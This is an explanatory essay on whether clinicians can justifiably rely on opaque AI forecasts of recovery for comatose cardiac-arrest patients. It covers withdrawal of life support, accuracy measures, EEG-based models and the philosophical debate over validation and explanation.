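# Trusting medical AI whose reasoning cannot be traced

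## Opaque predictions and decisions about life support

People who are resuscitated after their heart stops often stay in a coma because their brain has gone without oxygen. Machines and drugs keep them alive in intensive care while doctors and relatives decide whether to continue treatment. That decision relies on a prognosis, a forecast of how the patient's condition will develop, and above all on whether the patient is likely to wake. Researchers now train artificial intelligence (AI) systems to make this forecast. Many of these systems are opaque, or "black boxes", meaning that users cannot follow how the system got from its inputs to a given output. Philosophers, doctors and statisticians disagree about when a clinician is justified in relying on an opaque output. The question also arises elsewhere in medicine, such as in reading scans and choosing drugs, but comatose patients are an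 especially hard case because a mistaken forecast can lead doctors to withdraw treatment that would have saved the patient's life.

### The decision and its timing

*Perils of Label Indeterminacy* (Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Elmer, 2025) reports that US hospitals admit over 150,000 people a year after resuscitation from cardiac arrest, and that around 70% of them die in the hospital. Most of the deaths from brain injury follow withdrawal of life support (abbreviated WLST in the medical literature), according to *Part 11* (2025), a chapter of the American Heart Association's resuscitation guidelines. In these cases, the medical team predicts a poor outcome and then stops the treatments, such as mechanical ventilation, that keep the patient alive.

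The patient cannot take part in the decision, so a surrogate, usually a relative, makes it. Under the American Heart Association's *Part 3* (2025), the chapter on ethics, the surrogate should choose what the patient would have wanted, or what is in the patient's best interests if nobody knows. The forecast is in principle only one input, but in practice it comes close to determining the decision. Schoeffer and colleagues report that most American surrogates continue treatment when doctors see a good chance of recovery, and most choose withdrawal when doctors see none.

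For days after a cardiac arrest, a comatose patient who will wake can look much like one who never will. *Early Versus Late Wake‐Up Call After Out‐Of‐Hospital Cardiac Arrest*, the protocol of a Danish trial, explains that doctors have traditionally sedated these patients largely to cool the body and suppress the shivering that cooling provokes. Cooling slows the body's clearance of the sedatives, as does the kidney or liver failure that often follows an arrest, according to Kim, Oh and Lim (2026) in *Differentiating Late Awakeners from Non-Awakeners in Comatose Cardiac Arrest Survivors*. An injured brain may also be more sensitive to the drugs. A patient who does not respond on the second day may therefore have irreparable brain damage, or may still be under the effects of a sedative such as midazolam.

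In *Recovery Potential in Patients After Cardiac Arrest*, Elmer, Coppler and colleagues (2025) studied a registry of 2,391 comatose patients at one centre in Pittsburgh. Patients who regained consciousness and left hospital alive took a median of 47 hours to wake, and a quarter of them took more than 91 hours. When the medical team withdrew life support because of a poor neurological prognosis, it did so at a median of 76 hours after the arrest, and within 37 hours in a quarter of cases. These ranges overlap heavily, so some patients lost life support at a point when others who later woke were still unconscious. Nobody can observe what would have happened to the patients whose life support was withdrawn if they had been given more time.

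Patients at other hospitals have taken longer to wake. Lybeck, Cronberg and colleagues (2017), in *Time to awakening after cardiac arrest and target temperature management*, counted 496 awakenings in a large trial of temperature control. The median was day 4 and the latest was day 22. In Seoul, Kim and colleagues studied 213 patients who were still comatose 72 hours after their hearts restarted. Twenty of them (9.4%) woke later, and of the 19 with a six-month follow-up, 14 had a good neurological outcome. The true share of late awakeners may be higher, because the researchers counted as non-awakeners some patients who died or were taken off life support before anyone could assess their recovery. Among patients who were not cooled and eventually woke, estimates of the share who woke within 72 hours range from 64% to 88%, according to the *Guidelines for Neuroprognostication in Comatose Adult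 Survivors of Cardiac Arrest*.

For these reasons the American Heart Association recommends that teams combine several kinds of test and wait to interpret them together until at least 72 hours after the patient is back at normal temperature and off sedatives. For a cooled patient, that usually means five days or more after the arrest. But during the wait, patients who cannot recover undergo further intensive treatment, families live longer with the uncertainty, and beds stay occupied. Much of AI's appeal here is that it could provide a forecast that is both early and accurate.

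### Where opacity comes from

The sociologist Jenna Burrell, in *How the machine thinks*, identifies three sources of opacity in systems such as spam filters and credit scores, all of which also occur in hospitals. A company may keep its model secret. A user may lack the training to understand a model even when they can inspect it. Or the model may be too complex for anyone to follow, including its designers. A deep neural network, for example, passes a patient's data through a huge number of numerical weights, no single one of which corresponds to anything a doctor would call a reason.

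These sources of opacity call for different remedies. Disclosure ends secrecy, and illiteracy can be fixed by training, at least for people with time to train. Neither removes complexity, since a hospital could publish every weight and send every doctor on a course, and the model's reasons would still be unclear. The philosophical dispute is mostly about this last kind of opacity. Holm (2023), in *On the Justified Use of AI Decision Support in Evidence-Based Medicine*, describes black boxes as systems too complex for humans to understand why an input led to an output, and he counts the most accurate machine-learning models among them.

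A simple model can still be opaque to the person at the bedside. Kim and colleagues built one that predicts late awakening from two facts: the peak blood level of neuron-specific enolase, a protein that injured nerve cells release, and whether the patient blinks when a doctor touches the cornea. A level below 90 nanograms per millilitre together with a preserved blink suggests late awakening. Suppose a hospital's software applied this rule but displayed only "late awakening unlikely". A night doctor who had never seen the rule, and a daughter who had to decide for her father, would understand the prediction no better than if a neural network had produced it. Opacity therefore depends on the user as well as the system. The difference is that someone could look up the two-fact rule and show it to them.

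### What "accurate" means

A user who cannot inspect a model's reasoning can still test how often the model is right. Validation does this by comparing the model's predictions with outcomes in patients it was not trained on. The most informative tests use patients from another place, period or setting. But accuracy has several aspects, and a model can do well on one and badly on another.

In a hypothetical example, doctors continued treating ten patients until the outcome was clear. On the third day, a model estimated each patient's chance of recovery, and the hospital counts any estimate below 10% as a prediction of a poor outcome.

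| Patient | Forecast chance of recovery | Reading at the 10% cut-off | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1% | Poor outcome | No recovery |
| B | 2% | Poor outcome | No recovery |
| C | 4% | Poor outcome | Recovered |
| D | 5% | Poor outcome | No recovery |
| E | 8% | Poor outcome | No recovery |
| F | 50% | Recovery possible | No recovery |
| G | 60% | Recovery possible | No recovery |
| H | 85% | Recovery possible | Recovered |
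| I | 90% | Recovery possible | Recovered |
| J | 95% | Recovery possible | Recovered |

*Sensitivity* is the share of patients with a poor outcome whom the model flags. Six patients did not recover and the model flagged four of them, so sensitivity is 67%. *Specificity* is the share of recovering patients whom the model leaves unflagged. Four patients recovered and the model left three of them unflagged, so specificity is 75%. The fourth, patient C, received a *false prediction of poor outcome*, a forecast of no recovery for a patient who would recover if treatment continued. In a real ward, C might well have died because doctors stopped treatment. This is why the American Heart Association ranks specificity above every other property of a test that predicts poor outcome. High specificity is not enough by itself, since a model that never flagged anyone would score 100%.

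The *AUC* (area under the curve) does not use a cut-off. It is the chance that the model ranks a random patient who recovers above a random one who does not, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Pairing each of the four patients who recovered with each of the six who did not gives 24 pairs. H, I and J each rank above all six patients who did not recover, which gives 18 correct pairs. C ranks above only A and B, which gives two more. The AUC is therefore 20/24, or 0.83.

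*Calibration* is the match between predicted and observed frequencies. Of patients given a 10% chance of recovery, for example, about 10% should recover. The ten forecasts in the table add up to four expected recoveries, and four patients recovered, so on average the match is exact. The five lowest forecasts add up to only 0.2 expected recoveries, yet one of those patients recovered. Even if those forecasts were perfectly calibrated, there would be at least one recovery in such a group about 19% of the time, so five patients are too few to show whether the low forecasts are too low. To find out, a hospital needs a great many patients with forecasts in this low range, where families withdraw life support.

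A model can have a good AUC and still be badly calibrated. If every forecast in the table were divided by ten, the ranking would stay the same, and so would the AUC. But even J's forecast would then be 9.5%, all ten patients would fall below the cut-off, and specificity would drop to zero. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, make the same point with a real model for ovarian tumours, whose AUC would still be 0.91 if all its probabilities were divided by 100. They conclude that no AUC is high enough to certify a model as useful.

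They also insist that the cut-off should come from medical rather than statistical considerations. The same reasoning applies to coma. Let *B* be the benefit of continuing treatment for a patient who will recover, and *H* the harm of continuing it for one who will not. At a chance of recovery *p*, continuing is worthwhile on balance when *pB* is greater than (1 − *p*)*H*. A hospital that stops below 10% therefore treats a recovery as worth nine times the harm of prolonged treatment without benefit, and one that stops below 1% treats it as worth 99 times that harm. Elmer and colleagues used 1% as the main dividing line in their analysis because medical stakeholders in earlier research had identified it as clinically relevant. In the table, a rule of stopping only below 1% would have saved C, and all six patients who did not recover would have stayed on life support longer.

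Kim and colleagues chose the figure of 90 on the two-fact card with less thought, using the Youden index, which finds the highest sum of sensitivity and specificity. Van Calster and colleagues object to this practice in general because it assumes that sensitivity and specificity matter equally, which is almost never true in medicine. The meaning of these measures also depends on what a model is designed to detect. The card detects awakening, so its sensitivity of 70% means that it caught 14 of the 20 late awakeners and missed six. That is tolerable if a hospital uses the card as a reason to keep waiting, as Kim and colleagues propose. If a hospital took a negative result as a reason to stop, those six would be false predictions of poor outcome, and the AUC of 0.90, though respectable, would not reveal them.

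### Reliance, trust and justification

Holm draws on a standard philosophical distinction between genuine trust, which is a response to someone's motives, and mere reliance on a thing that works. A doctor who misleads a family betrays them, which a failing ventilator cannot do. An AI system has no motives of the right kind, so on this account it can merit reliance but not genuine trust. The daughter at the bedside will usually have both attitudes, because part of what she trusts the doctor to do is rely on the right instruments.

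People can trust a system more or less than it deserves. In *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*, Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021) treat trust as mainly a psychological state and point out that people tend to trust algorithms too much.

A clinician can have good grounds for believing that an output is true (epistemic justification) without having good grounds for acting on it (practical justification), because the latter also depend on values and on the harm an error would do. In an example from Véliz and colleagues, an algorithm may justify a clinician in believing that a patient has cancer without justifying chemotherapy. Similarly, a doctor might have excellent grounds for believing that a comatose man has a 4% chance of waking, and his family might still reasonably continue life support because he had always said he would want any chance at all. Another family given the same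 forecast might reasonably stop because the patient had different wishes. Holm concludes that no AI output, however accurate, can determine a treatment decision by itself, because reasoning about what to do always includes premises about what matters to the patient.

The two kinds of justification are harder to separate than this suggests. Véliz and colleagues warn that an algorithm with an apparently factual job may contain value judgements. Coma forecasts are a good example, since somebody has to decide what counts as recovery. Most studies reserve "favourable outcome" for patients who regain independence. Elmer and colleagues also included patients who left hospital conscious but dependent on others, reasoning that most improve in the following months. For the same patient, a model trained on the stricter definition will give a lower chance of recovery, and a family told only "4%" cannot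 tell which definition the number refers to.

Holm's paper also sets out the two main positions. On the Validation View, a clinician is justified in using a black-box device's output in decision-making if the device has been validated by the standards that medicine applies to the safety and reliability of drugs and devices. On the Explanation View, a clinician is justified in using the output only if she has been offered a post-hoc explanation that enables her to understand why the device produced that output. A second method generates this explanation afterwards, for example as a heat map over a scan.

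The Validation View thus gives a sufficient condition for using a system's output, and the Explanation View gives a necessary one. They conflict when a system has passed its tests but its outputs come without an explanation. One can reject both views by holding that validation is sometimes not enough and that an explanation would not supply what is missing. Both definitions also refer to "using" an output in decision-making, which covers both believing a forecast and withdrawing a ventilator because of it. An argument may justify believing the forecast without justifying the withdrawal.

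## How AI systems forecast recovery from coma

Doctors already forecast recovery from coma without AI, so the value of an AI forecast depends on what it adds to theirs. Every available test is sometimes wrong, so doctors combine several that tend to fail for different reasons.

### The forecast without AI

The current European rule covers patients who still cannot obey commands 72 hours after their hearts restarted. Nolan, Sandroni and colleagues (2025), in *European Resuscitation Council and European Society of Intensive Care Medicine Guidelines 2025*, consider a poor outcome likely when such a patient has at least two of these six signs:

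- The pupils do not react to light, and the patient does not blink when a doctor touches the cornea.
- A small electric pulse at the wrist produces no response in the sensory area of the brain on either side.
- More than 24 hours after the arrest, the electroencephalogram (EEG), a recording of the brain's electrical activity from electrodes on the scalp, is nearly flat or alternates between flat stretches and bursts. Neurologists call the alternating pattern burst suppression.
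- The blood level of neuron-specific enolase exceeds 60 micrograms per litre at 48 or 72 hours.
- Continuous jerking of the whole body lasts 30 minutes or more during the first 72 hours.
- A brain scan shows widespread damage from lack of oxygen.

Among patients without these signs, doctors look for favourable signs, such as moving away from pain or a continuous EEG. In one study, more than 80% of patients with two favourable signs and no unfavourable one had recovered well six months later. If the signs are inconclusive, Nolan and colleagues advise doctors to keep observing the patient and repeat the assessment.

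The American Heart Association relies on the same families of tests, but it also accepts a high blood level of neurofilament light, another protein from damaged nerve cells, as supporting evidence of a poor outcome. Nolan and colleagues do not yet recommend this test because studies have not established a cut-off, although it has outperformed neuron-specific enolase.

Sedatives can distort some of these tests by suppressing reflexes and movement or, in high enough doses, by producing burst suppression on their own. They do not change a scan or the blood level of a protein. Nolan and colleagues suggest waiting at least five half-lives of the slowest-clearing drug for a reliable examination. Propofol, a short-acting sedative, has a half-life of up to 4.7 hours, so five half-lives can take about a day. In a study of 460 patients treated before or after a hospital changed its sedatives, the odds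 of a late awakening were 92% lower with propofol and remifentanil than with midazolam and fentanyl.

Three studies, each at several hospitals, tested the 2021 version of the European rule on a total of 1,791 patients and found no false predictions of poor outcome. But almost half the patients got no clear forecast, and 21% of those patients recovered. According to the review *Neuroprognostication in unconscious patients after cardiac arrest*, the favourable signs added in 2025 could reduce the share without a clear forecast to between 20% and 30%.

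AI might therefore help by giving a forecast sooner and by giving one for patients whom the rule leaves undecided. It might also make the reading of tests more consistent. In a trial in which each hospital read its own EEGs, the worst patterns, which doctors regard as close to conclusive, had a specificity of only 93% among 845 patients. Nolan and colleagues suspect that some hospitals had not applied the definitions of these patterns well.

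### From brain waves to a probability

An EEG monitor can run for days and produce far more data than a specialist has time to read closely. Before a model can use the recording, someone has to clean it. Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Robust EEG Characteristics for Predicting Neurological Recovery from Coma After Cardiac Arrest*, describe the steps:

1. They took the signals from 19 electrodes at standard positions on the scalp.
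2. They kept only frequencies between 0.5 and 45 cycles per second, which removes slow drift and the hum of mains electricity.
3. They converted every recording to 256 measurements per second, because the hospitals' machines had used anything from 200 to 2,040.
4. They cut the recording into two-second segments and threw out those whose voltage swung by more than 300 microvolts or by less than 1, since extreme values would distort the analysis.

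Each remaining segment is a block of 9,728 numbers (19 electrodes, two seconds, 256 measurements a second). Zhu and colleagues calculated summary features from such blocks, but a neural network can take the numbers directly. In a convolutional network, a common type for signals and images, the first layer slides many small templates along the signal and measures how well each stretch matches them. Later layers combine these matches into larger patterns, and the last layer outputs an estimated probability of a good outcome.

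The network learns its templates during training. Developers give it many segments, each labeled with the patient's eventual outcome, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to bring the outputs closer to those outcomes. Every segment from a patient carries the same label, even if those two seconds contain nothing informative.

The software averages the segments' probabilities to get a forecast for the patient. Suppose five segments from a comatose woman score 0.02, 0.05, 0.03, 0.60 and 0.05. The average is 0.15, which is above the 10% cut-off from the earlier example, so the software does not predict a poor outcome. If she had moved slightly during the fourth segment and the cleaning step had discarded it, the average of the other four would be just under 0.04, and the software would predict a poor outcome.

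A doctor who saw the five scores could follow the averaging, and an engineer could explain why the cleaning step had removed a segment. The step between cleaning and averaging, in which the network scores each segment, is opaque. The fourth segment might have scored 0.60 because of a brief return of normal rhythm or because of a twitching muscle, and no one can tell which from the network's weights. A second network with the same overall accuracy might score that segment quite differently.

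The method of Zhu and colleagues is easier to inspect. They calculated the strength of the signal in five frequency bands, the similarity between the signals at each pair of electrodes, and the share of time the EEG was suppressed. They then fed some of these features into CatBoost, a program that adds up the results of many small decision trees. Similar low-frequency signals at distant electrodes were associated with a poor outcome, and similar high-frequency signals at neighbouring electrodes with a good one. A neurologist can discuss whether these associations make sense, but it is still hard to follow how the many trees add up to a forecast for an individual patient.

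### How accurate the EEG models are

*Can artificial intelligence improve the diagnosis and prognosis of disorders of consciousness?* (Bonanno, Cardile and colleagues, 2025) covers 21 studies, including one of an early opaque network from 2019. The network's developers compared it with visual readings by experienced neurophysiologists. Twelve hours after cardiac arrest, it identified 58% of the patients who went on to have a poor outcome, and it did not wrongly predict a poor outcome for any who recovered. With a different cut-off, it identified 48% of the patients who recovered, but wrongly predicted a good outcome for 5% of those who did not.

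Doctors have to wait much longer than 12 hours before they can use the same recording to predict a poor outcome. Nolan and colleagues advise them to disregard flat and burst-suppressed EEGs during the first day, because many patients who later recover have them. A network that is accurate at 12 hours presumably uses finer features than the patterns doctors have named. This is a reason to want such a network, but it also makes the forecast hard for a neurologist to check by looking at the same trace.

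Most early studies had few patients, all from a single hospital. The I-CARE consortium therefore pooled 56,676 hours of EEG from 1,020 comatose patients at seven hospitals in the United States and Europe. PhysioNet, an open archive of medical recordings, used these data for its annual challenge in 2023. The organisers released data from 60% of the patients for training and withheld the rest, 10% for interim scoring and 30% for the final test, so that no team could tune its model to those patients' outcomes.

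Zhu and colleagues, who took part in the challenge, explain that it ranked models by the share of poor outcomes they could identify while giving a false prediction of poor outcome to no more than 5% of the patients who recovered. The limit accounts for the two kinds of error being unequal, which an AUC does not, but it is still very loose for a decision about life support. Of the 607 patients in the public data, 225 made a good recovery, and a model could have wrongly predicted a poor outcome for 11 of them within the limit. The score was a way of comparing algorithms, and a winning score does not show that a model is safe to use at the bedside.

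The CatBoost model reached an AUC of 0.87 in fivefold cross-validation. Zhu and colleagues divided the patients into five groups, trained the model on four, tested it on the fifth, and repeated this until each group had served as the test. This guards against a model that has merely memorised its patients. But the test patients came from the same pool of hospitals as the training patients, with the same equipment and sedation practices, so cross-validation here is a weaker test than a trial at a hospital that contributed no data.

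A much simpler method has produced a similar figure. Wang, Sheng and Li (2026), in *Prognostic assessment of comatose patients after cardiac arrest*, had doctors score five visible features of the EEG, such as its amplitude and whether it reacted to a pinch or a shout, and add up the points. On the first day, the total had an AUC of 0.912. This does not show that the score is better than CatBoost, because the patients were different. All 251 came from one hospital in Chongqing, only 45 of them recovered, and the researchers judged recovery at discharge, which misses anyone who improves later. Still, a doctor can see where every point in the score came from. An opaque network needs to do clearly better on the same patients to justify its opacity. The most important comparison is among patients whom the existing rule leaves undecided, because a model can get a high AUC by ranking the obvious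 cases correctly.

### What a record of no errors can show

Several of these results include a claim that no patient was wrongly predicted not to recover. The evidence for that claim is stronger when more patients recovered, because only their predictions could have been wrong in this way.

Suppose a test wrongly predicts a poor outcome for a proportion *p* of the patients who would recover. The chance that it makes no such error among *n* of them is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Statisticians usually rule out a value of *p* if it would make the observed result less than 5% likely. Setting (1 − *p*)ⁿ equal to 0.05 and taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so the largest *p* not ruled out is about 3/*n*, a result known as the "rule of three". A test that made no errors in *n* such patients could still have a true error rate that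 high.

In the Korean study *External validation of the 2020 ERC/ESICM prognostication strategy algorithm after cardiac arrest*, 108 of 660 unconscious patients (16.4%) recovered, and the European rule made no false predictions among them. The rule of three gives an upper limit of 2.8%. The published limit is 3.4% because the researchers used a two-sided interval, which replaces the 3 with about 3.7. The last column of the table shows how many unconscious patients a study would need at the Korean recovery rate.

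| Patients who recovered, with no false predictions | True error rate could be as high as | Unconscious patients needed |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | about 610 |
| 300 | 1% | about 1,830 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | about 18,300 |

Elmer and colleagues took the 1% threshold from their medical stakeholders, but many clinicians want a stricter one. In a survey of 640 healthcare providers cited by Nolan and colleagues, 51% would accept an error rate of no more than 0.1% when withdrawing life support from patients who might otherwise recover. Showing an error rate that low would take 3,000 recoveries, and the three validation studies of the European rule had only 1,791 patients in total, including those who did not recover.

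The same arithmetic applies to AI models. The hidden test set of the PhysioNet challenge had about 306 patients. If 37% of them recovered, as in the public data, about 113 did, and a model that made no errors on them could still have a true error rate of 2.7%. Small studies can look more reassuring than they are. Wang and colleagues found abnormally low amplitude after the fifth day in 37 patients, none of whom recovered. But only 23 patients in that period recovered, so the true error rate of this sign could be around 13%.

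The rule of three also assumes that future patients will resemble those in the study and that researchers know who would have recovered. Withdrawal of life support undermines the second assumption, because when a patient dies after it, a prediction of poor recovery counts as correct even if the patient would have recovered with continued treatment. This problem affects the Korean result less than most, because doctors withdrew life support from only 12 patients in the whole registry.

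### Forecasting after one day

Conventional tests may also become usable before 72 hours, because many hospitals no longer cool comatose patients and only prevent fever, which requires less sedation. *Early Prediction of Neurological Outcome After Cardiac Arrest* (Moseby‐Knappe, Westhall and colleagues, 2026) describes EARLY-NEURO, a study of whether doctors could forecast outcomes reliably from 24 hours.

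The study, which does not involve AI, includes patients who are unconscious 24 hours after a cardiac arrest outside hospital. Each patient has a brain scan, an EEG and a blood test for neurofilament light. The researchers hypothesize that any two bad results will predict a poor outcome at six months with no false predictions. They plan to fix and publish the cut-off for the blood test before they see the results, so they cannot choose one that happens to fit. Specialists who do not know how the patients fared will read the scans and EEGs according to set criteria.

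EARLY-NEURO is part of a larger trial that randomly assigns patients to deep or minimal sedation, so researchers can measure how much sedation interferes with each test. An AI network trained on recordings from heavily sedated patients may have learned some patterns that reflect the drugs, and it would need to be validated again on patients who receive less sedation.

One unavoidable weakness of the design is that the doctors treating the patients see their own hospital's EEG readings and may use them in treatment decisions. The protocol strongly discourages them from withdrawing life support on neurological grounds before 72 hours, but it does not keep the results from them afterwards. The protocol was published in April 2026 and reports no findings yet. If the hypothesis holds up, an AI system that offers an early forecast will have to compete with two ordinary tests that a doctor can explain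 to a family.

### Tests for hidden awareness

Another use of AI is to find out whether an unresponsive patient is aware now. Some patients understand a command and try to follow it, but their injury prevents any visible movement. Doctors call this cognitive motor dissociation. In 2019 a team led by the neurologist Jan Claassen at Columbia University asked unresponsive patients with brain injuries to do things like make a fist, and used AI to search their EEGs for signs of an attempt. The AI found such signs in 15% of them.

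Healthcare in Europe's *BCI could help comatose patients communicate* (2026) describes a study the team reported in October 2026, in which patients also got feedback. Each patient heard a beeping tone through headphones, and a recorded voice asked them to change its frequency by trying to open and close their hands. A computer analysed their EEG during each attempt and adjusted the tone accordingly. Of 41 clinically unresponsive patients, about a third learned to control the tone within a few days of their injury, including every patient in whom a separate examination had found cognitive motor dissociation.

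These findings bear on prognosis because patients with hidden awareness are more likely to regain consciousness and everyday abilities. They also differ from a forecast because a doctor can explain what a positive result means, even if the software that picks out the signal is hard to follow. The doctor can tell a family that their mother was asked to try to move her hand and that her brain responded, which gives them a reason for hope that does not depend on understanding the algorithm.

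A negative result is much less informative than a positive one. The patient may have been asleep or sedated, or may have lost the ability to understand speech. In the 2026 study, about two-thirds of patients did not manage the task, but that alone does not show they were unaware. The test is therefore better suited to supporting continued treatment than to justifying its withdrawal. The study also covered acute brain injury in general, so it provides little evidence about cardiac arrest in particular.

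### An opaque network and an interpretable brain model

Researchers can also use an opaque network to learn how coma works. Daniel Toker and colleagues did this in a 2026 study in *Nature Neuroscience*, which Piacente describes in a Spanish newspaper article, *Una “caja negra” y un “cerebro de cristal” podrían ayudar a restaurar*. They trained a deep neural network to detect consciousness, using more than 680,000 ten-second recordings of brain activity. They then set it against an interpretable model, a set of equations for the activity of large groups of nerve cells. The parameters in these equations stand for biological quantities, such as the strength of a connection. Setting the two models against each other produced realistic simulations of conscious and comatose brains. The team validated the system with data from 565 patients, healthy volunteers and animals.

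Because the second model is interpretable, the team could see what had to change in the simulated brain to make it comatose, then look for the same changes in real brains. The model predicted damage to a pathway through the basal ganglia, a group of structures deep in the brain, and scans of 51 patients with disorders of consciousness supported this. It also predicted stronger coupling between the cells that inhibit activity in the cortex, which was supported by tissue from six comatose patients and by experiments on rats.

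The model's results also suggested a possible treatment, high-frequency stimulation of the subthalamic nucleus, another structure deep in the brain. When the team gave the network EEGs recorded from patients before and after stimulation, it gave the later recordings higher scores for consciousness. Martin Monti, one of the researchers, cautions that nobody yet knows whether the stimulation would wake an unconscious patient.

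This work helps to explain why brains lose consciousness. It does not forecast whether a comatose man will regain consciousness or explain why the opaque network gave his EEG a particular score, which his family might ask about. But it does show that an opaque system can generate ideas that researchers can check by independent means, and when the system is used this way, its opacity does little harm.

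### Use in hospitals

Neither the American nor the European guideline recommends using AI to forecast recovery. The prognosis section of the American Heart Association guideline does not mention AI, though it notes interest in automated ways to assess whether an EEG reacts to stimulation. In the European guideline, Nolan and colleagues say automated EEG analysis may reduce subjectivity, but they want prospective studies at several hospitals before judging its accuracy. They are also cautious about software that measures brain swelling on CT scans, although it has performed as well as or better than manual measurement in a few studies. The European Resuscitation Council's *ERC Guidelines 2025 Systems Saving Lives* (2025), a separate chapter on the organisation of care, lists AI as a topic. The Columbia tests for hidden awareness are not available outside research. A hospital that routinely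 based decisions about life support on an AI forecast would go beyond what either guideline recommends.

Doctors already use one opaque calculation in ordinary care. Nolan and colleagues recommend that doctors test the pupils with an automated pupillometer if they have one, because it can detect reactions too small for the eye to see. These devices commonly summarise the reaction in a single score, the neurological pupil index, which they calculate with a proprietary formula. The formula is opaque because it is secret, which is the first of Burrell's three kinds of opacity, and doctors seem to accept this readily.

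Doctors have good reason to accept the pupil index. It measures a reflex that they can also check with a torch, and under the European rule absent pupil reactions count only if the corneal reflex is absent too, and even then as only one of the two signs required. A neural network that reads the EEG could supply another sign under the same rule. A model that merged the EEG, the scan and the blood tests into a single percentage would be harder to accommodate, because the doctor could no longer see whether two separate tests agreed.

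## The case that validated accuracy is enough

Doctors who use the pupil index rely on a formula they have never seen, but they can check its result with a torch. On the Validation View, enough testing would justify their reliance even if they could not check the result themselves. Defenders of this view point to how medicine already treats drugs and experienced doctors. They also offer a philosophical account of how people can learn from instruments they do not understand.

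### Treatments that worked before anyone knew why

The philosopher Alex London published the best-known version of the argument in 2019. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked. They have prescribed lithium as a mood stabiliser for half a century, and its mechanism is still uncertain. *The promise and perils of AI in medicine* (Sparrow and Hatherley, 2019) spells out the inference that if a doctor can be justified in prescribing a drug that nobody can explain, she can also be justified in relying on a generally reliable AI system that nobody can explain.

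London adds that explanations have a poor record in medicine. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed removing as much breast tissue as possible would make the cancer less likely to return. Clinical trials eventually showed this theory was false, but by then many women had had larger operations than they needed. In another trial, researchers gave beta-carotene and retinol to people at high risk of lung cancer, but stopped early because those taking the supplements were developing lung cancer and dying at a higher rate than the control group. About nine in ten drugs that enter development never win approval, although each presumably had a plausible theory behind it.

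Engineers can explain why an arch will bear a load because they know nearly all the causes involved. Medicine rarely has such knowledge, so London thinks a careful test of whether something works should count for more than an explanation of why it should work. London calls a blanket preference for simpler models a "lethal prejudice". If an opaque model detects more treatable disease than a transparent one, choosing the transparent one harms patients.

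The comparison with drugs sets a demanding standard, though. Regulators normally approve a drug because patients who received it in randomised trials did better than those who did not. A coma model that has only ranked stored EEGs, like the entries to the PhysioNet challenge, has not been tested this way. London accepts this, and wants trials that compare AI with standard care on outcomes that matter to patients, rules that confine each system to the tasks its developers have validated, and further checks after hospitals adopt it. None of the EEG models for coma described above has met that standard.

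Véliz and colleagues point out that aspirin acts on the body in the same way year after year, whereas many algorithms change as they take in new data, so a hospital would have to freeze the model or keep validating it. How an algorithm works also depends on people, while how aspirin works is a fact of nature, so a hospital can ask a developer whether a transparent model would have done as well. If it would, London's argument gives no reason to choose the opaque one.

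### Accurate for which question?

A well-known example seems to show that doctors need to see inside a model. Rich Caruana and colleagues reported in 2015 that a neural network for predicting death from pneumonia ranked patients with asthma as less likely to die than others. These patients were surviving because hospitals sent them straight to intensive care. A hospital that used the predictions to decide whom to send home would have put them in danger. Caruana's team preferred a less accurate model that they could read and correct.

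London argues instead that the mistake would be to use the network for a purpose for which nobody had validated it. Its predictions were right about who was likely to die under usual care, but wrong about who would be likely to die without intensive care. He adds that a readable model can invite the same mistake, because people tend to take its associations for causes.

Coma forecasts have the same ambiguity. They can estimate a patient's chance of recovery under usual care, which includes the chance that doctors withdraw life support, or the chance of recovery if treatment continues. A family deciding about life support needs the second estimate. A model trained on ordinary hospital records may be estimating the first, and could still look very accurate.

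London's reading leaves open how anyone would notice such a mismatch in a network nobody can inspect. Researchers could compare its forecasts for pneumonia patients with and without asthma, but only if they thought of asthma. A readable model would show them the odd association even if they hadn't thought of it. So validation can serve the purpose London gives it, provided somebody knows enough medicine to choose the right question.

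### The charge of a double standard

Doctors' reasoning is not very transparent either. Patients in a clinic often differ from those in the trials, so doctors adjust the evidence for age, other illnesses and much else. London describes the knowledge behind these adjustments as a set of associations stored in the neural network in the doctor's head, which is also opaque to other people. Two equally qualified doctors may reach different conclusions about the same patient, and it may be unclear what information either of them used.

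A doctor can usually give reasons for a decision, but she may have put them together afterwards, and they may not be what led her to it. London argues that this presents critics with a dilemma. If a plausible account after the event is enough, a second program can often produce one for an AI system too. If critics demand that every step be traceable, most human judgements fail as well. Durán and Jongsma (2021) point out in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?* that doctors are still responsible for how they use MRI scanners, even though they cannot fully explain how the scanners work.

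In one respect, a model is easier to check than a consultant. A hospital can run the model on thousands of old cases and count its errors, then change the model and count again, which it can't do with a consultant's intuition.

The force of the charge depends on what the AI would replace. The European rule for predicting a poor outcome after cardiac arrest counts named signs, which any colleague can verify, so replacing it with an opaque network would make the prediction harder to trace. But in the studies of the 2021 rule, almost half the patients got no clear forecast. For them, an opaque model would compete with a doctor's overall impression, whose error rate nobody has measured as researchers have measured the rule's. For these patients, it seems fair to hold the model and the doctor's impression to the same test.

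### Computational reliabilism

London's argument is mainly about medical practice. Durán and Jongsma add a theory of knowledge, *computational reliabilism*. It is a form of reliabilism, the view that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it. A nurse can know a patient's temperature from a reliable thermometer without knowing how the sensor works.

Durán and Jongsma first argue that looking inside an algorithm would help less than people hope. Suppose a hospital adds a second program that explains the coma network by highlighting stretches of the EEG. A doctor can learn about the network from the highlighting only if the second program describes the network correctly. But that program is also an algorithm whose reasoning she cannot trace. She could ask for a third program to check it, and then a fourth. Eventually she has to accept some program because it is reliable, and she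 could have accepted the network on the same grounds.

This regress is a good objection to explanations that a second program generates, but it does not apply to a model simple enough to read directly, such as the two-fact card for late awakening.

According to the positive part of the theory, people are justified in believing an output if a reliable algorithm produced it. In Durán and Jongsma's example, a system called dose-AI calculates chemotherapy doses, and staff are justified in believing that a dose is right because dose-AI gives trustworthy results most of the time. A reliable system's next results are more likely to be trustworthy than those of a system whose earlier successes were luck.

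A short record cannot distinguish an accurate model from a lucky one. If 100 models predict by coin flip whether coma patients will recover, each has a 1 in 32 chance of being right about five patients in a row, so about three of them will have a perfect record. A model that is right 95% of the time may have the same record, but its chance of being right about the sixth patient is still 95%, while each lucky model's chance is 50%.

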